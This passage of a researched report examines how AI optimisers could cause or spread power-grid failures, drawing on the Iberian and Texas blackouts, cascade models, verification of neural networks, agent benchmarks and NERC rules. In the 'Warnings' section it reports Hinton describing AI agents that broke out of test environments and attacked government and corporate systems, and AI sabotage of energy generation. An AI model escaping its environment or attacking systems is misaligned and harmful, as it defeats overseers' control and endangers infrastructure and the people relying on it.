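Xiao and colleagues' references are also weak on this point. Their sources for the blackout are an article about Portugal's health service, a general article on blackouts and a commentary published a week afterwards. Their source for what the AI systems supposedly missed is a survey from 2022, three years before the blackout. They also repeat an early figure of 15,000 MW lost within five seconds, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) reported two days after the event. The expert panel's later timeline starts with smaller losses,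 totalling 2,010 MW over 20 seconds.

Some tool in the control room may have used machine learning and failed to warn anyone. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that the published reports do not document which tools Spain's operator had or how they performed. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, worked from the panel's earlier factual report. Its sponsors, Iberdrola and Endesa, own power stations in Spain and have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator. But according to Euronews (2026), the panel's final report also faulted operators for a lack of real-time monitoring, since nobody identified a risk even as voltage approached critical levels.

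The blackout is better evidence for automation than against it. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and noted that rapid switching can outpace software that reassesses the grid every five or ten minutes. Automatic controls on the reactors could have reacted within the final half minute, which was too short for people to respond. Such controls would need only a simple local rule, not machine learning.

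### Texas, February 2021: electricity and gas

In Spain and Portugal, the damage spread mostly from electricity to other systems. In the Texas crisis of February 2021, it also spread back to electricity through the gas system. Gas-fired power stations supply much of the state's electricity, and many gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors run on electricity.

Severe cold hit the gas and electricity systems at once. Gas production in Texas fell by almost half at its lowest point, according to the US Energy Information Administration. In their joint report of November 2021, FERC and NERC attributed a little over two-fifths of the fall in gas production in the region to freezing and other weather problems, and roughly a fifth to loss of electricity. Some of those power losses came from fallen lines. Others came from the rolling outages that utilities imposed to save the grid. Most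 gas facilities were not on the utilities' lists of customers to protect, so the outages also cut off some of the fuel for power stations.

If every 1,000 MW of cuts also disabled 100 MW of gas-fired generation, g in the last section's feedback formula would be 0.1, and an initial shortage of 1,000 MW would grow to about 1,111 MW. Nobody seems to have measured g for Texas, and it probably changed as pipelines lost pressure.

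In the terms introduced earlier, the cold was a common cause, and the gas system's loss of electricity escalated the damage. FERC and NERC attributed about 44% of the power station failures to frozen equipment and 31% to fuel problems, and the cold also directly caused much of the fuel shortage. Water systems suffered both burst pipes and lost power, and more than 14 million Texans were told to boil their water.

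An AI tool could repeat the utilities' mistake. A program that chooses which circuits to switch off so as to affect the fewest homes would favour a remote circuit that supplies a gas compressor and six houses. Avoiding this depends more on good records than on clever software. PJM's experimental method for choosing feeders would also need records of which ones supply gas facilities.

### A model of sudden collapse

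Some theorists think that two networks that depend on each other are fragile in a way that neither would be alone. The best-known model, in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), pairs every node in a power network with a node in a communications network. If either node in a pair fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest surviving part of its own network.

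The model starts by removing some power nodes at random. Their communication partners fail, which breaks the communication network into pieces. The nodes in the smaller pieces then fail, and so do their power partners. That breaks up the power network further, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

For two very large random networks whose nodes have k links on average, the fraction P of pairs still working at the end satisfies

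P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

where p is the fraction that survived the initial removal. The term in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one link to the working part of its own network. The formula squares it because both nodes in a pair need such a link. For a single network, the same formula applies without the square.

Suppose k is 4. If 38% of the nodes fail at first, a single network ends with about 55% of its nodes working, and the paired networks end with about 37%. If 39% fail at first, the single network still ends with about 54% working, but the paired networks collapse completely, with almost no warning to someone watching them deteriorate.

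Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated the process with Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003, which Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren consider the only one in continental Europe as severe as the Iberian blackout. Using maps of Italy's high-voltage grid and an internet network, they linked each server to the nearest power station and showed how removing one station could set off failures that passed back and forth between the two networks. They wrote that in the real blackout, power station shutdowns disabled communications, which caused more shutdowns.

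The investigation by UCTE, the association of European grid operators at the time, gives a different account. Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity that night. A line in Switzerland tripped at 3:01 after current arced to a tree, which overloaded a second Swiss line. Operators phoned Italy to ask it to reduce its imports, but the reduction was too small and too late. The second line touched a tree and tripped at 3:25, and the remaining lines into Italy disconnected within seconds. Italy's grid frequency collapsed less than three minutes later. UCTE did not list a communications failure among the main causes. The blackout therefore does not confirm the model, although the maps of Italy make it easier to picture.

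### Why realistic physics gives a different answer

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues challenged the model. They simulated a grid in which power flows according to physical laws and overloaded lines trip. They connected it to a communication network that let a control centre see overloads and adjust generation and demand to relieve them. They tested three versions that differed in how easily failures could pass between the two networks. In all but the most extreme version, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable.

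Both results follow from the models' assumptions. In the 2010 model, links between the networks can pass on failures but never help stop them, so adding links can only do harm. Korkali and colleagues included a useful function for the communication network, and its benefits usually outweighed the extra failures it passed on.

The 2010 model also has no backup, so a communication node fails the moment its power node does, and vice versa. During the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed in about half a minute, while masts with working batteries stayed on for hours. Their later failure could have slowed the restoration but not contributed to the collapse. Substations also keep carrying current when they lose contact with the control room, because protection works locally. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) later showed that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the networks decline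 gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

The 2010 model also simplifies the physics. It counts a node as working if the node is connected to the largest surviving part of its network. In Spain, however, power stations shut down while they were still connected, because the voltage was too high. A small island of grid can also keep running after it separates if its own supply and demand balance. The model can therefore understate or overstate how far a failure spreads. Korkali and colleagues' version is closer to a real grid, but it is still a simulation, and the benefits it shows depend on the control centre making good decisions during a cascade.

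That last assumption matters most for an AI optimiser. Korkali and colleagues' result is more relevant if the optimiser helps operators relieve overloads and the grid can run without it. The 2010 model fits better if thousands of batteries stop working when they lose contact with a cloud service that itself needs the grid. Neither model represents an optimiser that stays online and sends wrong instructions, which good communications would deliver faster and to more equipment.

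### How an optimiser's error could reach other sectors

An AI failure would usually spread beyond electricity by causing a loss of power. For example, an AI forecasts too little demand, the operator runs short of power and cuts off customers, and then trains, pumps and phones fail in an order that depends on how long their backup power lasts. At each step, someone has a chance to stop the damage. Measures against ordinary blackouts also limit the harm from AI errors, since good generators protect a hospital whatever caused the blackout.

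Gas is a partial exception. A bad forecast can leave gas-fired power stations idle overnight, so that the operator has to start many at once in the morning. They then draw more gas than the pipeline company planned for, and pipeline pressure can fall before anyone loses electricity.

Failures can also spread without passing through the grid. If a water company, a railway and a grid operator all use the same cloud service, supplier or AI model, one fault can affect all of them while the power stays on. A software failure spread this way in Spain on 20 May 2025, three weeks after the blackout, when a network change at the telecom company Telefónica cut off phone services (Bathgate, *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage*). The emergency number 112 stopped working in several regions (IEEE ComSoc, *España hit with major telecom blackout after power outage April 28th*). In July 2024,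 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks worldwide. Neither case involved an AI error or is known to have caused a blackout.

Sharing a system also makes simultaneous failures much more likely, as with the battery fleets that depend on one cloud service. If a grid operator and a water company use the same AI model and it fails for both, the water company may be short of good information on the day it loses power.

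AI agents that pass work to each other could add more links of this kind. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, describe how an error in one agent can spread to others that rely on its output, and a fault in a lower layer of shared software or data can spread up to the agents that use it. They recommend checks between layers, so that an uncertain result goes to a person or a fallback before anything acts on it. Their chapter sets out a research agenda and offers no evidence from power grids.

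### Warnings of an AI-caused blackout

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, predicted a disaster that would make people take AI seriously. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as telling *The Guardian*, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." His example was an AI-powered attack on energy generation that causes a massive brownout and brings down the financial system or power grids for a long time. He did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident.

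Hinton has in mind sabotage by AI systems, acting alone or directed by people. He pointed to recent cases in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked government and corporate systems. Those cases make AI-driven hacking a real concern, but to cause a lasting blackout, an attacker who had broken into an office network would also have to reach the equipment that controls power and defeat local protection systems. Removing AI optimisers would not prevent such an attack, because a grid that used no AI could still be a target.

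In February 2026, the research firm Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It described the cause as an unintentional error, such as a wrong setting or a flawed update. For instance, a model might misclassify a change in demand as instability and disconnect customers or whole sections of grid that were in no danger.

Such a failure is physically plausible where software can switch off customers without approval. A conventional update has already broken one such program, which Duke used for rotating outages. But Gartner's example also requires the AI to have direct control over large parts of a grid, and operators still describe their tools as mostly informing or recommending. The forecast date is a judgement, and there is no record of similar failures from which to calculate it.

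## Can these systems be validated before the grid relies on them?

An operator with no record of an AI optimiser's past failures can try to create one by testing. Tests show fairly quickly whether the optimiser usually works. They are much worse at showing that it almost never fails badly, because failures rare enough to tolerate are unlikely to occur during a practical trial.

Suppose a tool fails λ times a year on average, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in T years is then e^(−λT). The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

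λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

By the rule of three described earlier, ten years without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the tool fails less than once every 3.3 years. To show that it fails less than once a century, the operator would need about 300 failure-free years. A single failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 474 years.

Counting individual decisions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A dispatch program that runs every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. After a year without errors, the rule of three limits its error rate to about one decision in 35,000, which still allows three bad decisions a year.

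A good fallback makes the target much easier to reach. If the fallback works 99 times out of 100, the tool can fail once a year and still cause harm only once a century, and three years without a tool failure are enough to show that. But the operator must also show that the fallback is this reliable, which takes about 300 successful drills in a row, or one a week for nearly six years. The calculation also assumes that whatever breaks the tool doesn't also disable the fallback.

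### Pooling experience across grids

Thirty grids that use the same tool for ten years collect 300 grid-years of experience. This would be enough if each grid's record were independent of the others, but neighbouring grids have the same storms, and copies of one model have the same flaws. A common approximation for the number of independent grids that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

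where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is 0.2, thirty grids are worth about 4.4. Ten years of experience then amount to 44 grid-years, which can rule out only a failure rate above one in 15 years. Nobody can measure ρ from a record that contains no failures, so the operators would have to guess it.

Each grid could instead train its own model on its own data. The models' failures would probably be less correlated, but one model's record of running without failure would also be weaker evidence that the others are reliable.

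Past experience also loses value as the tool and the grid change. A model that engineers retrain every three months goes through 40 versions in ten years, and none of them is in use for more than three months. Treating a slightly updated model as the same tool is a judgement that the statistics don't support, though it seems reasonable. The trial may also miss the dangerous conditions. If a model fails only in a kind of storm that comes once in 20 years on average, a ten-year trial has a 60% chance of containing no such storm.

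### Past data and trial runs

The easiest test uses past data. Engineers might train a demand model on data from 2019 to 2023, have it forecast 2024 and compare the results with what happened. This gives a good estimate of the average error and shows which ordinary days the model forecasts badly. The engineers have to give the model the weather forecasts that were available at the time, because using the actual weather would make it look too accurate. If they compare twenty models on 2024 and keep the best one, they need to test it on another year, because part of its lead was probably luck.

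Historical records are a better test of a demand forecast than of a dispatch program. A forecast hardly changes demand, so engineers can compare it with the demand that followed. A different dispatch would have changed the flows on the lines, and the records only show what happened under the dispatch actually used.

Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, surveyed about 110 experts, roughly half of them from grid operators and utilities. Of those surveyed, 65% named poor data, or a lack of links between data sources, as a barrier. Conventional testing mostly looks for mistakes in code, but a learned model's faults may lie in its data, training or settings, and its behaviour can change when new data arrive. Cremer and colleagues also warn that a model may perform worse when it moves from its developers' computers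 to the operator's systems.

A parallel run can expose such problems. The new tool receives live data alongside the existing one, but its output controls nothing. Within months, staff can see how it responds when a meter stops reporting or a weather forecast arrives late. But if the new tool proposes sending 203 MW down the three lines and the old one schedules 200, staff don't learn how the grid would have behaved at 203. A parallel run also can't test for automation bias, because staff don't yet rely on the new tool.

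### Simulators and stress tests

A simulator can show how the grid would respond to the tool's decisions. Some operators are interested in digital twins, which are simulations kept up to date with measurements from the real grid. An engineer could start from this afternoon's conditions, remove a line, let the tool respond, and repeat this thousands of times overnight. Cremer and colleagues suggest testing first on clean artificial data for which the right answer is known. If the tool does badly on that data, the model or the way engineers have framed the problem is at fault. If it does badly only on real data, missing or noisy readings are the likelier cause.

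Simulation results depend on how well the simulator represents the equipment. For example, nobody could confidently program a digital twin to reproduce the unexplained generator trips in the Iberian blackout. A twin built from the energy management system's network model will also contain that model's errors. A program trained on a simulator by reinforcement learning can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. If simulated batteries respond instantly, the program may learn to wait until the last moment to use them.

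Duke's program for rotating outages, which failed during Winter Storm Elliott despite earlier tests in simulation, shows how little such tests may prove.

Engineers can also choose deliberately difficult cases. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that average performance is a weak guide to safety when rare events do most of the harm. They recommend judging a decision by the worst conditions within a stated set. In symbols, the aim is to choose the decision x that solves

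min over x of [ max over s in S of cost(x, s) ]

where S is the set of conditions. For a grid, S might contain every demand error up to 5%, the loss of any two lines and a cold front arriving up to six hours early. The paper is conceptual and doesn't report a test on a real grid. The hard part would be choosing S. If it is too small, it leaves out the day that matters, and if it is too large, no affordable plan can pass.

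Stress tests are good at finding failures but bad at estimating how often they will happen. Suppose a tool fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated storms, and storms like these come once in 50 years. The expected rate is one failure in 2,500 years, or one in 500 years if a warming climate brings the same storms once in ten years. Both estimates leave out any kind of storm that the engineers didn't think of.

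### Proving what a neural network cannot do

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated range, rather than testing a sample of them. This is possible for the neural networks that imitate optimal power flow because, once trained, they only perform a fixed series of calculations. Most of their units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

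A toy network with one such unit can show the idea. It reads the city's demand d, between 150 and 300 MW, and predicts how much power to send down the three lines:

g = d − 0.95 × max(0, d − 200)

The secure limit is 200 MW. When demand is below 200, the unit gives zero and g equals d, so the plan is secure. When demand is above 200, the formula simplifies to g = 190 + 0.05d, which is highest at d = 300, where it gives 205. These two cases cover every possible demand, so the worst violation is exactly 5 MW. A test limited to demands up to 280 MW would have found a violation of at most 4 MW.

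A network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ such cases, far too many to go through one by one. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, turned the search into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. Each unit, with input u and output z, gets a switch b that is either 0 or 1, and four conditions:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ u

z ≤ M × b

z ≤ u − m × (1 − b)

Here m and M are the lowest and highest values that u can take, and m is negative. If b is 0, the conditions force z to be 0, and if b is 1, they force z to equal u. The software then searches for the demand pattern that breaks a limit by the largest amount, and its answer is exact when the search finishes. It can discard whole groups of cases by showing that none of them could be worse than the worst one found so far.

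Venzke and colleagues tried this on seven test grids with up to 300 buses (a bus is a junction where lines, generators or customers connect). They let each load vary between 60 and 100% of its maximum and solved 100,000 examples per grid. On the grid with 118 buses, the networks broke a generator limit by about 8 MW in an average test case. The worst violation in all 100,000 examples was 149 MW. The proof found a demand pattern that would cause a violation of 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. For line limits, the worst example was 16 MW over and the proven worst case was 511 MW over. (These figures are averages over five trained networks.)

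The same method can also rule out a type of failure. On the grid with 57 buses, it proved that no demand in the permitted range would make the network overload a line, which no amount of sampling could have proved.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of demand, so training the network on a wider range than it will have to handle may reduce them. On three of the grids, narrowing the range in use from 60–100% to 68–92% of maximum demand cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), from the same line of research, reduced the proven worst case for generators by at least 25% by adding violations of generator limits to the training penalty.

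These proofs use a simplified model of the physics, DC power flow, which ignores voltage problems and reactive power. They also assume that every line is in service, so the guarantee no longer applies once a line trips. The 118-bus grid has 186 lines, so covering the loss of each one would take about 15 hours of computing at the 2020 study's average of about five minutes per proof. The neural network would first have to learn the right dispatch for each case.

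### Larger grids and the full equations

The full alternating-current equations contain products and squares of voltages, which make the exact method too slow. Newer verifiers instead calculate approximate lower and upper bounds on the neural network's output, which are easier to compute. If the upper bound stays within the limit, the neural network is safe over the whole range of inputs. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the range into smaller pieces, where the bounds fit more closely, and tries again. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a guide to a leading verifier, explains that a graphics chip can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out before the verifier reaches a conclusion, the operator still gets a valid bound, but it may be far too pessimistic.

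In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used this verifier on grids with 57 to 793 buses. One of their designs predicts the voltage at every bus, and from those voltages they can calculate every line flow and generator output and check all the limits. They also included a quick version of the proof in the training, so that the network learned to reduce its worst case.

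On the 57-bus grid, this removed every possible line overload within the range they studied. On the 793-bus grid, the proven limit on voltage violations fell from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times. The figure of 53 is physically meaningless and mostly reflects how loose the bounds were. The new limit is still too high, since grids usually keep voltage within 5 or 10% of normal, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it might need to come down further before widespread use. The largest violation in their 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35.

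Improving the guarantee made the network perform worse in ordinary tests on the 793-bus grid. The largest voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05. The predicted voltages matched total demand to within about 1.3%, but their average match at individual loads fell from 90% to 85%. The guarantee covers the voltages that the network predicts, but a real grid has to supply the actual loads, so its voltages would be somewhat different.

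Other researchers are trying to make verification easier. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) shrinks the networks so that there is less to prove. In the best case, the cost of their plans was within 0.03% of the optimum. *NNV3* (Johnson, 2026) presents a verifier with new test problems based on power grids and a mode that gives a probabilistic guarantee when a full proof would take too long. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves its results only for small systems and checks medium-sized ones by sampling. It argues that sampling makes the result for medium-sized systems "almost assured". This may be sensible engineering, but it does not prove the result.

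### How well do language-model agents do grid studies?

Language models are far too large for these proofs, and an instruction such as "find the dangerous outages" is too vague to turn into a formula, so researchers have to test the models on examples. Two sets of tests from June 2026 gave very different results.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests AI agents on 41 kinds of engineering task, such as calculating a fault current, setting a relay or scheduling a battery. A program checks each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the agent's written explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working through the Codex tool, gave workable answers to 40 of the 41 public tasks and to all 41 in a freshly generated set. Cursor's agent did equally well on this measure. Smaller and cheaper models did worse, with average scores between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, depending on the model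 and the software that connected it to the task. One reported a fault current a thousand times too small. Others planned to charge or discharge batteries beyond their limits, or wrongly judged whether equipment would ride through a fault.

A perfect score on 41 tasks is limited evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, the agent could still fail up to 7% of similar tasks. The tasks also used grids of only a few buses and provided all the necessary data.

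Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, set a more open problem on a test grid with 39 buses and 46 lines. The agent had to find the 20 pairs of lines whose loss would cause the worst overloads, out of 1,035 possible pairs. It could run a full calculation for only 80 pairs, but could use quick ranking tools to choose them. They ran the test under eight sets of operating conditions and compared four language models with simple scripts.

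| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Script that ranks pairs by how heavily loaded the lines are | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The winning script ranked pairs with a tool that the language models also had. GPT-5.5 could have matched the script by checking the first 80 pairs in that ranking. Qwen3.5 apparently followed a less useful list and did no better than chance. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but usually did not submit its report. Mistral-Nemo stopped early, after 28 checks on average, and repeated some of them. None of the four tried to reduce the overloads, although they also had a tool for that.

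GPT-5.5 was therefore nearly perfect at well-defined calculations but mediocre at deciding what to calculate. The second result is more worrying for a control room, because an engineer may notice a wrong number, but a report that leaves out a dangerous pair of lines looks just like a complete one. These models are several months old, and newer ones may do much better. The test covered only overloads, so it did not measure how the models handle voltage problems like those in Spain.

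### Checking each decision before it takes effect

An operator may not need to prove that a tool is always right if another program can catch its mistakes in time. Checking a plan is much easier than finding the best one. A conventional program can use a simple calculation to detect that the neural network's 203 MW plan is insecure, then reject it and use a safe one instead.

In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) prefer this approach to worst-case proofs, which they consider too pessimistic. They have a point, because the 2020 proofs let every load vary separately. A worst case might therefore combine full demand in one town with 60% in the next, which may never happen.

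Their program checks whether a plan is close to the cheapest possible without knowing the cheapest plan. It uses a property of linear optimisation called duality. Return to the city with 250 MW of demand, where distant power costs $20 per megawatt-hour, local power costs $60 and the lines can carry 200 MW. One neural network proposes 198 MW of distant power and 52 MW of local power, for $7,080 an hour. A second network proposes prices, say $59 for each megawatt of demand and $39 for each megawatt of line capacity. These prices are valid because neither plant could supply power for less: 59 − 39 is $20, the cost of distant power, and 59 is below the local cost of $60. Duality then guarantees that no permitted plan can cost less than

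250 × 59 − 200 × 39 = $6,950

The proposed plan costs at most $130, or 1.9%, more than the best one. The program uses the plan if the operator accepts a gap of up to 2%, but calls a conventional solver if the limit is 1%.

Klamkin and colleagues designed their method for planning and risk studies that solve tens of thousands of similar problems. On a model of the European grid with 9,241 buses, it was over 1,000 times faster than a conventional solver with a 2% tolerance, and up to 925 times faster with 1%. Its guarantee covers only cost. Their version of the problem allows overloads at a very high penalty price and leaves out the N-1 conditions, so an operator would still need a separate security check.

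Any arrangement like this can also slow down when the grid is under strain. If the neural networks pass 0.1% of cases to the solver on a normal day but 10% in a heatwave, the solver's workload rises a hundredfold just when staff are waiting for results.

### When the check makes the same mistake

A check is only useful if it can catch the tool's errors. If the state estimator puts the flow on the three lines at 200 MW when it is really 210 MW, an AI optimiser and a conventional solver that share this estimate will both pass the insecure plan, even if the solver's mathematics is sound.

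Writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail on different inputs either. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran each on a million random cases. Twenty-three were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in a few cases eight did. Shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently.

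The students had not copied from each other. Some cases were simply harder, and different people got them wrong. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this mathematically a year earlier. Let θ be the probability that a separately written program fails in a given situation. The probability that two such programs both fail, averaged over all situations, is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is larger when some situations are much harder than others.

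Suppose an AI optimiser and its checker are each wrong in one hour out of 1,000. If all hours are equally hard, both are wrong in one hour out of a million, or about once in 114 years. If all their mistakes fall in the hardest 1% of hours, each is wrong in a tenth of those hours and both are wrong in a hundredth of them, which is one hour in 10,000 overall, or nearly once a year. Extreme weather could easily concentrate both systems' mistakes in the same hours like this.

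Trashchenkov came across a recent example while building his benchmark. One task was to locate a fault from the readings of sensors along a line. Three AI agents gave the same correct answer, but the scoring program marked it wrong because of a small error in how it modelled the sensors. The program's self-test had missed the error because the reference solution used the same piece of code. The agents had not seen that code, and their disagreement with the scoring program exposed the mistake.

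A second program can still be useful. In Knight and Leveson's data, a majority vote among three programs was wrong less often than a typical single program. But multiplying two programs' failure rates does not reliably estimate how often both will fail together.

Separating the data is usually most valuable. A checker could compare the flow on a line with the reading from the neighbouring operator's meter at the other end, or use measurements that the state estimator doesn't. A fixed rule, such as a limit of 300 MW on any change in a power station's output within five minutes, needs no forecast, so it can't share the forecast's errors. The rule wouldn't catch an output set to 210 MW instead of 200 MW, but it would stop a mistyped digit that pushed the change over the limit.

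### What operators can audit after an event

To investigate a failure, people need a record of the input data and when they arrived, the exact version of the model, its output, the result of any check, any change a person made, and the command that was finally sent. Storage is not a serious obstacle. If a control centre keeps 10,000 readings every four seconds, at eight bytes each, it stores about 1.7 gigabytes a day.

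With these records, engineers can run the same version of the model on the same data and see whether it makes the same mistake. They can then change one input at a time to find out what triggered it. If correcting the reading from one weather station makes the forecast normal, they have probably found the cause, even though nobody can read the model's reasoning directly. The investigation is impossible if the vendor deletes the old version when it updates the model and the utility has not kept a copy.

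Language models are harder to audit because the same question can produce a different answer each time. A utility has to save each answer and every calculation the model requested. Mylonas and colleagues built their test around such a log, and gave the agent credit for identifying a dangerous pair of lines only if the log recorded that it had run the calculation. A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for this log because it can be fluent but physically wrong.

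Few utilities seem ready for this, if the expert who spoke to Wilden is right. The missing fault recordings from the Iberian blackout showed that the problem extends beyond AI. Virtual power plants may be especially difficult, because the grid operator sees only their total output, while a private company holds the records of the commands it sent to each device.

Audits are also useful when nothing has gone wrong. If a checker normally rejects 15 plans in three months and then rejects 30, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, and staff can look for the cause long before a blackout. Rejected plans are harmless failures, and an operator can collect more of them in a year than a grid has blackouts in a century. But they don't reveal mistakes that the checker misses, so staff should also compare a random sample of accepted plans with what the grid's meters recorded afterwards.

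## Which fallbacks and rules limit the dependence?

Testing and audits can reduce the number of bad decisions an optimiser makes. To limit the damage from the rest, operators need safeguards that still work when the optimiser fails, and regulators can require some of these.

### Layers that contain a failure

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on the optimiser's commands, such as the 300 MW cap on five-minute changes in the last section. It stops wild outputs and mistyped digits but not a steady error, because a program that moves a power station's output 300 MW the wrong way every five minutes will have moved it 900 MW after three commands. Forty battery fleets that each obey a 50 MW limit can still change supply by 2,000 MW together, so the grid also needs a limit on the total. Engineers also have to exempt emergency responses, since the grid may need a sudden change of 500 MW when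 a power station trips. This exemption means that an optimiser that wrongly detects an emergency can exceed the limit.

Protection relays disconnect a faulty line whatever the dispatch program has ordered, so a bad command rarely destroys equipment. But they can't keep customers supplied if the plan has overloaded several lines at once, and their disconnections may then spread the failure. The relays also have to stay independent of the dispatch program. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide to adopting AI from Idaho National Laboratory, lists AI that adjusts protection settings in real time as a possible future use. Such settings might suit the grid's condition better than fixed ones, but a single bad estimate of that condition could then make both the dispatch and the relay settings wrong.

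Keeping a simpler method ready to take over helps when the main tool crashes or staff stop trusting it. Jones and colleagues suggest that a failing system could revert to cautious fixed rules instead of halting, or that a utility could keep its traditional control system running as an active backup.

Grid operators need a rule for when to switch from an AI forecast to a simple one. Suppose the difference between the two normally follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. An operator who switches whenever they differ by more than 2,000 MW will do so for about 400 hours a year, mostly because of false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3,000 MW cuts the false alarms to about 24 hours a year, but the operator will then usually miss a 2,500 MW error in the AI forecast. If both methods use the same weather forecast, neither threshold will catch an error in it.

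Manual procedures are the most flexible fallback, because people can improvise when something unforeseen happens, but they are slow. If four operators have to phone 40 power stations and each call takes two minutes, a round of new instructions takes 20 minutes. That may be fast enough on a quiet night but not during a steep evening rise in demand, and operators could not control 8,000 home batteries by phone. To stay in practice, operators could run the grid without the optimiser for an hour every month, with extra reserve, on a day when a mistake would do little harm.

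A backup control centre covers a fire, a flood or failed communications at the main site, but not a fault in software that both sites run. When FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program moved to the backup server, it remained stalled. Running different software at the second site would avoid this problem, but staff would have to maintain and practise on both systems.

Local computing with its own power supply reduces circular dependence. A small battery-backed computer in a substation can keep controlling voltage after the telecom links fail. However, it acts mainly on local measurements, so it may relieve one line without detecting that it has overloaded another 50 kilometres away. A wrong setting copied to 10,000 such computers would also be a common-cause failure, and staff couldn't correct it remotely while the links were down.

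The EU's 2017 network code on emergency and restoration requires transmission operators to keep their critical control-room tools available for at least 24 hours without the main power supply. That would cover the 12-hour restoration in the earlier example, but not the four days that some places needed in 2003. It would do little to keep an optimiser running in a commercial data centre if the operator had not classed the optimiser as critical.

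### What NERC requires of control rooms

NERC's rules mostly concern what a control room must be able to do, whatever software it uses. NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (2016), standard EOP-008-2, covers reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities (which match supply and demand in each area). Each must have a current plan for meeting its obligations if it loses its main control centre. FERC lists the standard as approved.

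The standard allows up to two hours for the move to backup. Companies must test the plan every year and run on the backup for at least two hours. In 2003, only about an hour passed between the loss of the first major line and the start of the wider cascade. A company could therefore meet the two-hour limit even if its backup was not fully working until after a similar event was over. The plan must also describe how staff will manage the risk during the move, and the first few minutes of the move are the most important part to cover.

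A second set of rules covers real-time assessments, which check the grid's present condition and what would happen if a component failed. NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001-6, is meant to prevent instability and cascading outages. It requires transmission operators to ensure that an assessment is done at least every 30 minutes.

Companies need another way to complete real-time assessments if their usual tools fail. NERC's *Real-time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021) advises them to define when the alternate plan starts, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and to assign roles and hold drills. Suppose the last good assessment was at 14:00, the next is due by 14:30, and the contingency analysis fails at 14:05. If staff notice at once and start the alternate plan at 14:20, they have ten minutes to complete a study by other means. If they don't notice until 14:25, they have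 to skip the waiting period and will probably still be late.

Two more standards, IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1, deal with failures that operators might not notice. According to FERC's *RD16-6 Order*, they require companies to notify operators when alarms fail, show them the quality of their information and correct deficiencies in it. FirstEnergy's operators had no warning that their alarms had failed in 2003. NERC's *Technical Rationale TOP-010-1(i)* explains that a transmission operator must have criteria for judging its data, which might include flagging readings outside a set range. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i) R3 and IRO-018-1(i) R2 RTA Quality of Analysis* gives guidance on judging the analysis too, including alternatives to advanced EMS programs.

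In a 2017 standard, NERC required reliability coordinators to have redundant data links with other organisations that follow different routes, and to test the redundancy at least every 90 days. If a test fails, they must start restoring the redundancy within two hours.

All of these rules apply to AI tools as well as conventional ones, so NERC doesn't have to rewrite them for each new technique. But they deal better with missing data and stopped programs than with plausible wrong answers. A conventional state estimator often fails visibly when it can't reconcile its readings, whereas a neural network gives an answer for almost any input. Operators most need a warning when conditions fall outside a model's training data, but the standards don't specifically require one.

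### The EU's AI Act and official guidance
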